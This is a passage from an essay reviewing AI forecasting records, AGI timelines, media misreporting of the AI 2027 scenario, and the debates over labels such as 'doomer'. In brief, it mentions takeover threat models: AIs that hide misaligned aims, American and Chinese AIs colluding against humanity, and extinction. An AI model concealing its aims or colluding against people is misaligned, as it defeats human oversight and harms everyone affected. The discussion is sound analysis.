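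Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, made the broadest recent comparison. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked several groups' forecasts against 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked pretty well.

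| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
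| Annualized revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were too low, even though he was more optimistic than most of the panel.

The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, AI solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by December 2027.

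Todd's scoring is informal. He compares medians with results, and for his own five LEAP forecasts he checks whether the result fell inside the range he gave. Three did, and AI progressed much faster than he expected in the other two. Three out of five is about right if each range was meant to have a 50% chance of containing the result, but poor if the intended chance was 90%. The misses are also not fully independent, because FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the Millennium problems all require reasoning about problems with checkable answers. A single unexpected advance could make a forecaster wrong about all of them.

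Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

Todd gives two reasons for his own mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought about test scores in percentage points when he should have thought in ratios. If a score has doubled from 2% to 4% in six months, adding two points every six months gives 8% a year from now, but continuing to double gives 16%.

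### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Another group did better. Around the start of 2025, the newsletter AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the results.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
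| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecasts were nearly exact on two benchmarks and reasonably close on two others, but 20 points too low on hacking. The revenue forecast was about half the true figure, partly because the survey's starting value included an old number for OpenAI. Even tripling the correct starting value of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion, while revenue grew almost fivefold.

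The forecasters also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its ratings of its models' dangers during the year. They gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and 65% for models acting on their own. All three ratings rose. Those forecasts score 0.515 on the version of the Brier score used earlier, where 0 is perfect and answering 50% to everything earns 0.5. Three questions are too few to show much, but the group clearly did worse on risks than on benchmarks.

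The respondents were not typical of AI researchers. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and three-quarters gave it more than a 10% chance of leading to something "extremely bad". Their accuracy doesn't clearly support early dates, because respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 did about as well as those who expected it sooner. They did slightly better, in fact, though the difference could easily be chance. People who agree about next year's test scores can still disagree about how much those scores matter for AGI.

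Older forecasts have a mixed record too. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at 32 milestones that 352 AI researchers had forecast about six years earlier and judged the forecasts "just right" overall. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Recent forecasters, by contrast, have underestimated revenue.

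### What a good year for AI says about AGI

Ajeya Cotra's predictions for 2026 show how hard it is to get from small milestones to large ones. In January, Cotra chose five tasks she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones she gave about a 20% chance. As of August 13, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), AI had managed, or probably managed, three of the easier tasks: finishing a Pokémon game, making a simple visual novel, and solving the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It had arguably managed one of the harder tasks, producing research worthy of a top mathematics journal, though it may not have written the paper.

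If Cotra's probabilities were right, AI should complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December. The count in August was therefore only a little ahead of schedule, although Cotra thinks milestones are arriving 30–50% faster than predicted. Even so, Cotra doesn't think the faster pace automatically justifies raising the probability of the most extreme milestones, because the tasks had to be easy to specify and such tasks are also easier for AI. AI was still far from able to organize a wedding for 100 guests.

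Forecasters' dates for AGI have not simply followed benchmark results either. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, in 2025 Metaculus, Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford all moved their dates later, as Kokotajlo and Lifland did, even though AI was beating many forecasts of its test scores. Everyone in the comparison who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

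### Where Metaculus and the experts stand now

The Metaculus question on the first "general AI system" has the longest public record. The dates below are the community's medians. The figures for 2020 and February 2026 come from 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, and the early 2025 figure comes from an old copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020).

| When forecast | Median date |
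|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2070 |
| 2021 | 2049 |
| 2022 | 2037 |
| 2023 | 2033 |
| Early 2025 | April 2030 |
| February 2026 | 2033 |
| Second half of 2026 | November 2030 |

The latest Metaculus forecast gives a 50% chance that the date falls between March 2028 and October 2036. The median rose by three years and then fell back, so it is now close to where it was in early 2025.

None of these median dates has arrived yet, but one for an easier milestone has passed. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median of January 2026 for "weakly general AI", a single system that can do things like solve SAT math problems and explore a difficult video game. The question was still open when that month ended, and the median is now September 2027. One miss is weak evidence about accuracy, since half of all events should come after their median date.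 Still, this forecast was too early, unlike most of those that Todd checked.

LEAP's experts expect a much longer wait. Its eighth survey wave, from April 20 to May 11, 2026, defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a top-10% professional on at least 90% of the desk work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

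The 2050 date assumes that AGI comes this century. With an 80% chance that it does, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.80 × 50% = 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.80 × 62.5% = 50%). That is halfway between the experts' conditional figures for 2050 (50%) and 2065 (75%), so their overall median is around 2057. This is rough because it treats the medians as one person's forecast. The date may also be later than AGI itself, because most of the panel must agree first.

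The same wave repeated a question asked nine months earlier about AI's impact by 2040. Panelists rated the impact on a scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most people changed their answers only slightly. About 15% raised their answer by more than a level, and 11% lowered it by that much.

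AI was already catching up with the panel's forecasts for the end of 2026. When the survey opened, AI's time horizon on software tasks, at an 80% success rate, was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. This is limited evidence that 2050 is too late, because panelists may expect the long delay to come from work that is hard to test, and a software benchmark can't show whether they are right.

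### Two people who changed their minds

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, has changed his forecast a great deal. In a June 2025 post (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), he gave even odds that AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and even odds that it could learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. He thought models' inability to learn from experience was their main limitation. He compared using them to teaching the saxophone by letting each student play once, then sending them away and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong.

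In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, perhaps within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's success in mathematics was a major reason. Toby Ord had objected that AI can prove theorems but has shown little sign of asking deep questions. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI research requires the ability even less, because AI companies mostly want to know whether a new method works, while mathematicians want to understand why something is true. Anthropic also reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

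In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still says that the missing ability to learn makes today's models less productive, but he now thinks automated researchers will solve such problems quickly. He changed his mind partly because of new evidence and partly because he came to accept an argument that a co-author of *AI 2027* had made in reply to his 2025 post. The argument is weaker where experiments need a lot of computing power, since testing a new way to train a large model takes much more of it than checking a proof.

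Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher and one of the critics of Yudkowsky and Soares discussed earlier, has also moved his date earlier but still expects a long wait. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 dialogue, he expected AI to be able to do 99% of fully remote jobs in 40 years, while Cotra said 13 years and Kokotajlo said four. By *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (April 2025), he had cut his median for automating remote work to about 20 years. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel's interview with him and Kokotajlo, his median for full automation is 2040.

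Erdil doubts that AI can keep improving itself many times over using the same chips and much the same data. He gives this a 10–20% chance of happening in the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. If you trust them equally now and take their figures as 20% and 50%, seeing it happen would raise your confidence in Kokotajlo's view to 71% (0.5 / 0.7), and seeing it not happen would raise your confidence in Erdil's to 62% (0.8 / 1.3). Either result would still leave a lot of doubt about which of them understands AI better.

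Erdil has also made predictions for 2027 that are easier to check. He expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

### Why nobody can score a forecast of extinction

Metaculus forecasters give a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI. If humans survive, the best score goes to whoever answered 0%, and if they go extinct, nobody gets a score. A forecaster who believes the risk is 10% would therefore score best by answering 0%, though many may answer honestly anyway.

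Bets on extinction have the same problem, because nobody could collect their winnings afterward. A worried person can take money now and promise to pay back more if the world survives, but the terms they accept depend on how badly they need the money as well as how likely they think extinction is.

We can learn very little about a forecast's accuracy from survival alone. Suppose you think two forecasters are equally likely to be right, and one puts the risk of extinction at 10% while the other puts it at 1%. Both expect humanity to survive, so if it does, your confidence in the more optimistic forecaster should rise from 50% to just 52% (0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90) = 0.52).

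A good record of forecasting benchmarks can't substitute for a record of forecasting outcomes. Someone can predict next year's FrontierMath score by extending a trend, but predicting how transformative AI will go requires different knowledge, such as what aims an AI will have. Forecasters also improve by seeing their mistakes, which they couldn't do after human extinction.

It isn't clear that better forecasting tools help. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but says researchers still need to learn how well this skill carries over to other kinds, including conditional ones. Forecasts of outcome are often conditional, and nobody can score them if the condition never comes true.

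### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that governments should not rely on these probabilities. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and a scientist can sometimes calculate a risk from a well-tested theory. There are no past extinctions caused by AI to estimate from, and no tested theory of how one would happen, so Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the estimates are personal judgments that look more precise than they are.

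They also argue that a forecaster's record can't show skill at estimating very small risks. If 1,000 separate events each have a 0.1% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 1% for each is wrong by a factor of ten, but this adds only about 0.16 to their expected total Brier score. Each event that happens adds almost 2, whether they said 1% or 0.1%, so luck in how many events happen hides the mistake.

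Supporters of such estimates point out that good forecasters give reliable probabilities for elections and wars, which are also one-off events. But researchers know this because they have scored those forecasters on hundreds of similar questions. A better reply is that governments have to decide something anyway. Letting companies build superintelligence also relies on a judgment that the risk is acceptable, and nobody has tested that judgment either. On their If Anyone Builds It site, Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about dates, saying that people must be able to act while uncertain.

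People may not need precise numbers to agree on what to do. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about how likely an intelligence explosion is but agree that the world needs a serious plan for one. Narayanan and Kapoor favor policies that would be useful across a wide range of risk estimates. Their argument is a good reason not to base a law on the difference between 10% and 20%, but a much weaker reason to assume the risk is close to zero, because the skeptics' 0.12% is as untested as the concerned group's 20%.

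### Bad outcomes that people could check

Forecasters can be scored on smaller disasters. For example, LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance that AI will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when they would expect such an event, if it happens, and they gave a 25% chance of it coming by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying by 62% gives overall chances of about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035, so a first, weak test is five years away. Panelists most often expected the cause to be AI errors in critical infrastructure or a cyberattack.

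A good forecast of such an event wouldn't show that the same person is right about extinction. Someone could expect many fatal accidents and still think people will always be able to switch AI off. If the most dangerous AI hides its aims, as Kokotajlo fears, there might be no smaller disaster first. The question is more useful for testing people who say AI's harms will stay minor, or that society will prevent the serious ones.

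Even when a forecast can be checked, a closely related event may not count towards it. Experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models.

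The forecasts of cybercrime losses should be the first we can check. In 2025, Americans told the FBI they had lost nearly $21 billion to cybercrime. For 2026, the median expert predicted $25 billion if AI progress through 2030 is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid.

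## What do critics and supporters say when a date moves?

Most people hear about these forecasts only when somebody changes a date, long before anyone can score them. On January 6, 2026, the Guardian reported that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". The expert, Daniel Kokotajlo, had actually delayed his forecast of when AI would be able to write software without human help. He had never forecast a date for the destruction of humanity, though he had helped write a story in which it happens in 2030.

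### How a date for coding became a date for extinction

The article was more careful than its headline. The Irish Examiner's reprint, *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, mentions a "timeline for AI doom" in its opening sentence but explains there that the change concerns autonomous coding. It later adds that AI kills everyone in only one possible ending of *AI 2027*, and that the new forecast "does not contain a guess for when AI may destroy humanity".

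Other outlets dropped these details. The next day, eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) had the subheading "Leading AI Doomsayer Rethinks the Timeline for Humanity's End". TechCentral.ie changed the scenario's "mid-2030" to "the mid-2030s", about five years later. An article in the business magazine Inc., *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), begins with the claim that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, and nobody in its story dies of an AI attack until 2030. Inc. also presented Kokotajlo as retreating because he no longer knows whether or when AI will destroy humanity, but he had never claimed to know.

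The headlines have some basis. In the race ending, automated coding leads to automated research, then to superintelligence, then to extinction. If coding were automated three years later and every other step took as long as before, extinction would also come three years later. But that is true only if the race ending happens, and Kokotajlo's new date for coding gives no probability for that ending.

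### Three mistakes about the date

Later that month, the AI Futures Project published its correction, which named articles in the Guardian, the Independent, Inc. and the Daily Mirror. The project sorted their errors into three kinds, all about timing.

The most basic error was to imply that the forecasters were confident of 2027. They had stressed their uncertainty several times in *AI 2027* and have since added a paragraph about it to the foreword.

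The newspapers also compared two different statistics. The old figure, 2027, was the forecasters' most likely year. The new figure came from running the new model once with every setting at its median value, which can give quite a different date from the median of many runs. Mixing statistics can create a false delay. The imaginary forecaster from the start of this report had a most likely year of 2027 and a median of 2029 on the same day. A newspaper that reported the first number in January and the second in June would announce a two-year delay, though the forecaster hadn't changed their mind.

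Finally, several newspaper reporters mistook the dates from Eli Lifland's settings for Kokotajlo's, which were years earlier. The model's website showed results for Lifland's settings unless a visitor changed them, as a note in the corner explained. The website now shows Kokotajlo's settings first.

Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by less than three years since *AI 2027* came out, but Inc.'s readers would have thought that he had moved superintelligence from 2027 to 2034. The forecasters admit that comparing the wrong statistics was an easy mistake, because they hadn't prominently displayed their old medians or new most likely year.

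The newspapers were right that Kokotajlo expected AGI later than before, and other people did too. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host, describes how short timelines spread quickly through the AI world in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models. In the second half of the year, people's forecasts moved later than they had been before those models. Malcolm Murray, an AI risk expert whom the Guardian interviewed, thought people were noticing how uneven AI's abilities were.

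### Did the title invite the mistake?

The title *AI 2027* is likely to make readers think the scenario predicts 2027. Some people who share the authors' fears complained about it. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote online that the title gained attention but would hurt credibility once 2027 came. Kokotajlo replied that the team had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project and would probably have chosen another title if he had objected before publication.

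The team had held a survey to choose the name. One candidate was "What Superintelligence Looks Like", which Kokotajlo later wished they had used, though even its proposed web address contained 2027. The authors' main defense is that the title gives the year the story is set in, and that their website made clear it was not a confident prediction.

In the AXRP interview, Lifland gave a more practical reason for the year. When the team began writing, 2027 was about Kokotajlo's median. His median had moved later by the time they published, but resetting the story in 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. This is understandable, but it means the title gave an earlier year than the lead author's median when it was published.

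Lifland also explained that a detailed scenario is easy to criticize because each detail is unlikely, even if the overall picture is reasonable. The team thought the particular goals they gave their imaginary AI had perhaps a 10–20% chance of being right. If a story had five independent details, each with a 20% chance, all five would come true about once in 3,000 tries. Readers can learn from such a story without expecting it to happen, but the date was the one detail the team put in the title.

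I think the critics are right about the title, since many more people see a title than read a foreword. Lifland and colleagues made a similar choice in November 2026, when they titled their new forecast "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", though in the text they give Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) only a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

### "The Doomer narratives were wrong"

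David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had declared the warnings mistaken in a post on X on August 9, 2025, five months before the Guardian's article. OpenAI had just released GPT-5, which disappointed many people. The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted the statement on his blog, Marginal Revolution, under the title *David Sacks is correct*.

Sacks argued that "Doomer narratives" depended on a rapid takeoff, in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and become a godlike superintelligence. He said that instead, the leading models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and each model was developing its own strengths. He added that models could not set their own objectives and needed people to prompt them and check their work. He acknowledged that all this could change.

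Cowen was pleased with GPT-5 but thought it counted against extreme scenarios, whether destructive or utopian. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, went further than either of them and called the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong". Kokotajlo described Sacks's and Krishnan's posts as "deranged and/or dishonest". A kinder explanation is that they treated claims about pace, takeoff and danger as a single claim.

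The best-known reply about pace came from Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*. He imagined someone who heard in 1906 that the risk of a great war was growing, and announced in 1911 that the danger had been a fever dream. The comparison shows that a few quiet years are weak evidence against a warning, but not that the warning is right, because Mowshowitz chose a war that did come, and people in 1906 also feared things that never happened.

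His argument about GPT-5 is stronger. OpenAI had released only one notable model between GPT-3 and GPT-4 but several between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so GPT-5 looked like a small step from the model before it, even though total progress since GPT-4 was large. A model that continues a trend should hardly change the forecasts of people who expected the trend to continue, though people who had expected a great leap did have a reason to move their dates later.

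Mowshowitz thought Krishnan's view was reasonable if "imminent" meant within about a year, but not if it meant soon enough to matter for policy. Even Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had just argued in The New York Times that the dream of imminent superintelligence was ending, expected AGI in eight to 15 years. Mowshowitz considered that very soon for something so important.

Krishnan was clearly wrong that anyone had disproved early dates, and events in 2026 have made the claim look much worse. AI progress beat most forecasts, and Lifland and colleagues now expect AI to take over AI research in 2027. Nobody has shown that the early dates were right either, because TED-AI hasn't arrived.

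**Takeoff.** Sacks was right that the competition would stay close. In July 2026, Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* reported that a model from the Chinese company Moonshot had outranked Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a popular comparison of chatbots and cost roughly 40% less. That fall, Google DeepMind caught up with its American rivals on public benchmarks.

This is weaker evidence against a takeoff than Sacks thought, because a takeoff that hasn't begun can't have put one company far ahead of the others. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives more than two years after he wrote, and even then a Chinese company is only months behind. Present competition doesn't guarantee future competition either. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) gives the example of Google, which came to dominate a search industry that already seemed settled.

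Sacks also wrote that "we are seeing the opposite" of a model improving itself and leaving others behind. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI is now speeding up AI research considerably, though critics dispute how much. He has been right so far about rivalry between companies but dismissed self-improvement too early.

Sacks hoped that many competing models would keep one another in check. He thought the most likely bad future was companies and governments joining forces to censor and control people. Competition is a reasonable protection against a single company seizing power, but it doesn't help if several companies use similar training methods and all end up with models that have the wrong aims. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs make a deal at humanity's expense. That is only a story, but Sacks gave no reason to think that real AIs would refuse such a deal.

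His point that models have no objectives of their own is more relevant to danger, but it was more convincing when people had to guide every step than it is now that Claude leads more than a quarter of Anthropic's research and development. Still, leading an assigned project isn't the same as having dangerous aims. The forecast of extinction is still untested, because even Kokotajlo didn't expect extinction by 2026.

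Sacks also predicted that AI would not cause mass job losses. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*, answered with a survey showing a 140% jump in layoffs in July 2025, nearly half of them connected to AI and "technological updates". Sacks's prediction has held up so far, since AI has had no large effect on total employment.

### What a missed date can tell us

People have long made the mistake of dismissing a warning because its date was missed. In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, lists this among many failed forecasts. No computer beat the world champion in a match until 1997, so Simon and Newell were badly wrong about the date. But someone who concluded in 1968 that computers would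 never beat the champion would also have been wrong. The archive gives some reason to distrust early dates, but it lists only forecasts that failed or are still open, so it can't show how often AI pioneers were right.

But a missed date is sometimes good evidence against a warning. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will soon improve itself very quickly. If it does, she puts the chance of superintelligence by the end of 2027 at 80% and the risk of eventual catastrophe at 60%. If it doesn't, she puts both at only 10%. Her overall estimate of the risk of catastrophe is therefore 35%.

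If 2027 ends without superintelligence, her probability for the fast view should fall to

(0.50 × 0.20) / (0.50 × 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.90) = 18%

and her total risk to about 19%. The missed date has nearly halved her estimate, because her fears depended mostly on the same view of AI as her dates.

Ben has the same beliefs about timing, but he thinks the risk is 35% whether AI improves quickly or slowly. He is worried because developers don't know how to give an AI the right aims. When 2027 passes, he too should lower his probability for the fast view to 18%, but his estimate of the risk stays at 35%, so Sacks's argument applies to Ana's forecast but not to his.

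Many people who warn about AI describe a view like Ben's. When Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* collected their views in late 2025, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that the case "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner said AGI would be a huge deal if it were possible at any time in the next 30 years. But the researcher Jeffrey Ladish was relieved, saying "Thank God we have more time". He can consistently welcome a delay and remain worried if he thinks more time reduces the risk without removing it.

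Kokotajlo's view is somewhere between Ana's and Ben's. A long delay should reassure him somewhat, since he has been less pessimistic about superintelligence that arrives after 2030, but it wouldn't remove his fear that AI might have the wrong aims and hide them.

Critics fairly object when someone uses an early date to alarm people and then says the date never mattered once it has passed. People who give warnings could avoid this by saying beforehand how much a missed date would change their estimate of the risk.

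### When the model behind the date is wrong

The most detailed criticism of *AI 2027*'s dates appeared in June 2025, when a computational physicist who blogs as titotal examined the model's code. One of the model's curves assumed that each doubling of AI's time horizon would take 10% less time than the one before. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, even an infinite number of doublings takes only

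4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

So on this curve, in less than four years AI will be able to complete tasks of any length, regardless of how capable it is today. Titotal pointed out that the curve would predict superhuman coding by the end of 2029 even if today's AI could handle only tasks that take a person a billionth of a second. The forecasters had given this curve roughly a 40% chance of being right.

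Titotal also found that running the model backward implied that AI progress in 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022, although one of the forecasters believed that AI tools had sped up research on algorithms by only 3–30%. The team had published a curve based on benchmark scores, but the simulation instead used dates that the forecasters had entered themselves. A graph that they shared widely didn't come from the model. Titotal then drew six defensible fits to the data, and their predictions for superhuman coding ranged from less than a year away to ten years away to never.

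Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and agreed to fix several. They maintained that superhuman coding by 2027 was a serious possibility and that no better model existed. At first they didn't expect the corrections to change their median much, but they later accepted that they might. That July, Lifland moved his forecast to a later date, partly because of corrections to the model.

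Titotal's criticism was a good reason to trust the dates less, but it has little bearing on the danger, because a mistake in a curve for coding ability doesn't show what aims an AI will have. Titotal also doubts that better software alone can set off an explosion in AI progress, which needs a separate argument. If Titotal is right about that, it does affect the danger, because people would have longer to notice problems.

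A correct date wouldn't answer the criticism of the model either. Even if AI takes over AI research in 2027, the curve that titotal criticized will still have predicted superhuman coding within a few years from almost any starting point. The forecasters' newer model has different problems, since it assigned a very low probability to the acceleration METR reported in November 2026.

### When a date moves earlier

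That acceleration produced the opposite kind of headline. On November 19, Croxton (2026) wrote in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, on the military news site Defense One, that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". This was more careful than the January headlines, because "may" and "as soon as" show that next year is the early end of a range. However, Lifland and colleagues expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and that milestone comes before superintelligence.

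An earlier date doesn't prove that AI is dangerous, for the same reason that a missed date doesn't prove it safe. Suppose METR's findings are four times as likely if the fast view is right. Ana, starting again from 50%, should raise her probability for that view to 80% and her total risk from 35% to 50%. Ben should also raise his probability for the fast view to 80%, but his risk stays at 35%. (If he also thought that developers needed time to solve the problem, his risk would rise.)

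Lifland and colleagues also argue that companies are not on track to give a Superhuman AI Researcher the right aims, and that China could probably steal the method for training one. Their new date makes both problems more urgent, but METR's measurements of research speed are not evidence for either, so a reader could accept those measurements and still think that such an AI's aims would be easy to control.

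Public alarm can also grow without new evidence. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted a warning about extinction that drew more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million. Fortune (2026) attributed the difference to the warning's reach and the political climate rather than to a better argument.

A week later, Brown (2026), in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, reported that people in the AI industry thought AI could exterminate humanity "within the decade". This is a forecast of an outcome with a deadline but no probability. If people are still alive in 2036, critics may call it another failed prophecy, and supporters may reply that "could" was not a prediction. Both would have a point, which is why such warnings need to include a probability.

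### "Doomers", "hype" and "skeptics"

The labels in these arguments often hide whether someone is talking about a date or an outcome.

| Label | The view it is aimed at | Who uses it | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doomer | AI is likely to cause a catastrophe (or, loosely, AGI is near) | Opponents of regulation, journalists, some people who share the worry | A few, often as a joke or about their past |
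| Hype | AI is improving very fast and AGI is near | People who doubt early dates or distrust AI companies | Almost nobody, about their own forecasts |
| Skeptic | AGI is far away, or it will not be very dangerous | Researchers and people on both sides | Many of the people it describes |

"Doomer" should refer to a forecast of outcome. Bove (2026) used it in Fortune for the view that AI without constraints will eventually do more harm than good, which is far milder than expecting extinction. According to Obsolete, many people given this label would rather call themselves AI safety advocates. Other writers attach a date to the word. daveshap, in *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence*, described the *AI 2027* forecasters as "Doomers" who predict that superintelligence will take over by 2027 unless people pause for four months. That description treats one ending of a story as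 a firm forecast.

After the blogger at Deep Dish stopped calling himself a doomer, readers objected that he was still one, just with longer timelines. In *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom*, he agreed that this would be fair if he only doubted that language models could become AGI. But he also expects AGI to understand explanations and respond to reasons as humans do, which makes him more hopeful about how it will treat people. After reading the comments, he moved slightly back toward the doomers, because a mind that thinks much faster than people could still be dangerous.

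Marcus uses a narrower phrase in the title of *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, where he argues that talk of imminent AGI made governments eager to use unreliable AI in war. He also fears that people will ignore the warnings when real AGI arrives, as in the story of the boy who cried wolf. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) similarly argues that activists who wanted to slow AI down have sped it up. Both complaints are about the effects of warnings, so they could be right even if the warnings are accurate.

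Critics who call a forecast "hype" are usually objecting to its date and the forecaster's motives. Heads of AI companies benefit if investors and job applicants think AGI is near, and their forecasts have sometimes been much too early. In March 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. By September, Mowshowitz put the figure at about 40%, and at 20–25% for code that companies put to use. One of Mowshowitz's readers suggested that Amodei might have meant only code at Anthropic, in which case he could have been right. Mowshowitz couldn't see how Anthropic gained from such a bold claim unless Amodei believed it.

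People can also benefit from late forecasts. A company that wants to avoid regulation benefits if politicians think AGI is far away. In the discussion of Mowshowitz's *GPT-5*, a reader complained that investors say AGI is near when they want to invest in software and far away when they want to sell hardware. Mowshowitz thought GPT-5 had merely given officials in Washington a new argument for policies they already favored.

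A forecaster's motive is a reason to check a forecast, but it doesn't show that the forecast is wrong. In Todd's comparison, company heads were only slightly too optimistic. When Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, many readers accused him of repeating company hype, but the numbers he gave for AI's progress turned out to be too low.

"Skeptic" is the least hostile of the three labels but perhaps the most confusing, because skeptics doubt different things. The skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study doubted that AI would cause a catastrophe this century, but not that it would become very powerful. Marcus doubts the early dates but worries a lot about what governments will do with AI. One reader of Mowshowitz's reply to Krishnan was surer than ever that language models would not become AGI, yet gave about a 20% chance that they would transform the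 world or kill everyone.

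## Which decisions depend on the date?

A new date matters only if it gives people a reason to act differently. Toby Ord compares transformative AI to a volcano near a town, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others expect one in ten years or more. Whether the town should prepare at all depends mainly on how much damage an eruption would do, but how it should prepare depends on the date. If the volcano may erupt this year, the town needs an evacuation plan, because earthworks to divert the lava would take too long to build. If the town has ten years, the earthworks may save far more than an evacuation plan would. Because the experts can't settle the date, Ord would have the town work on both.

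### Whether to prepare at all

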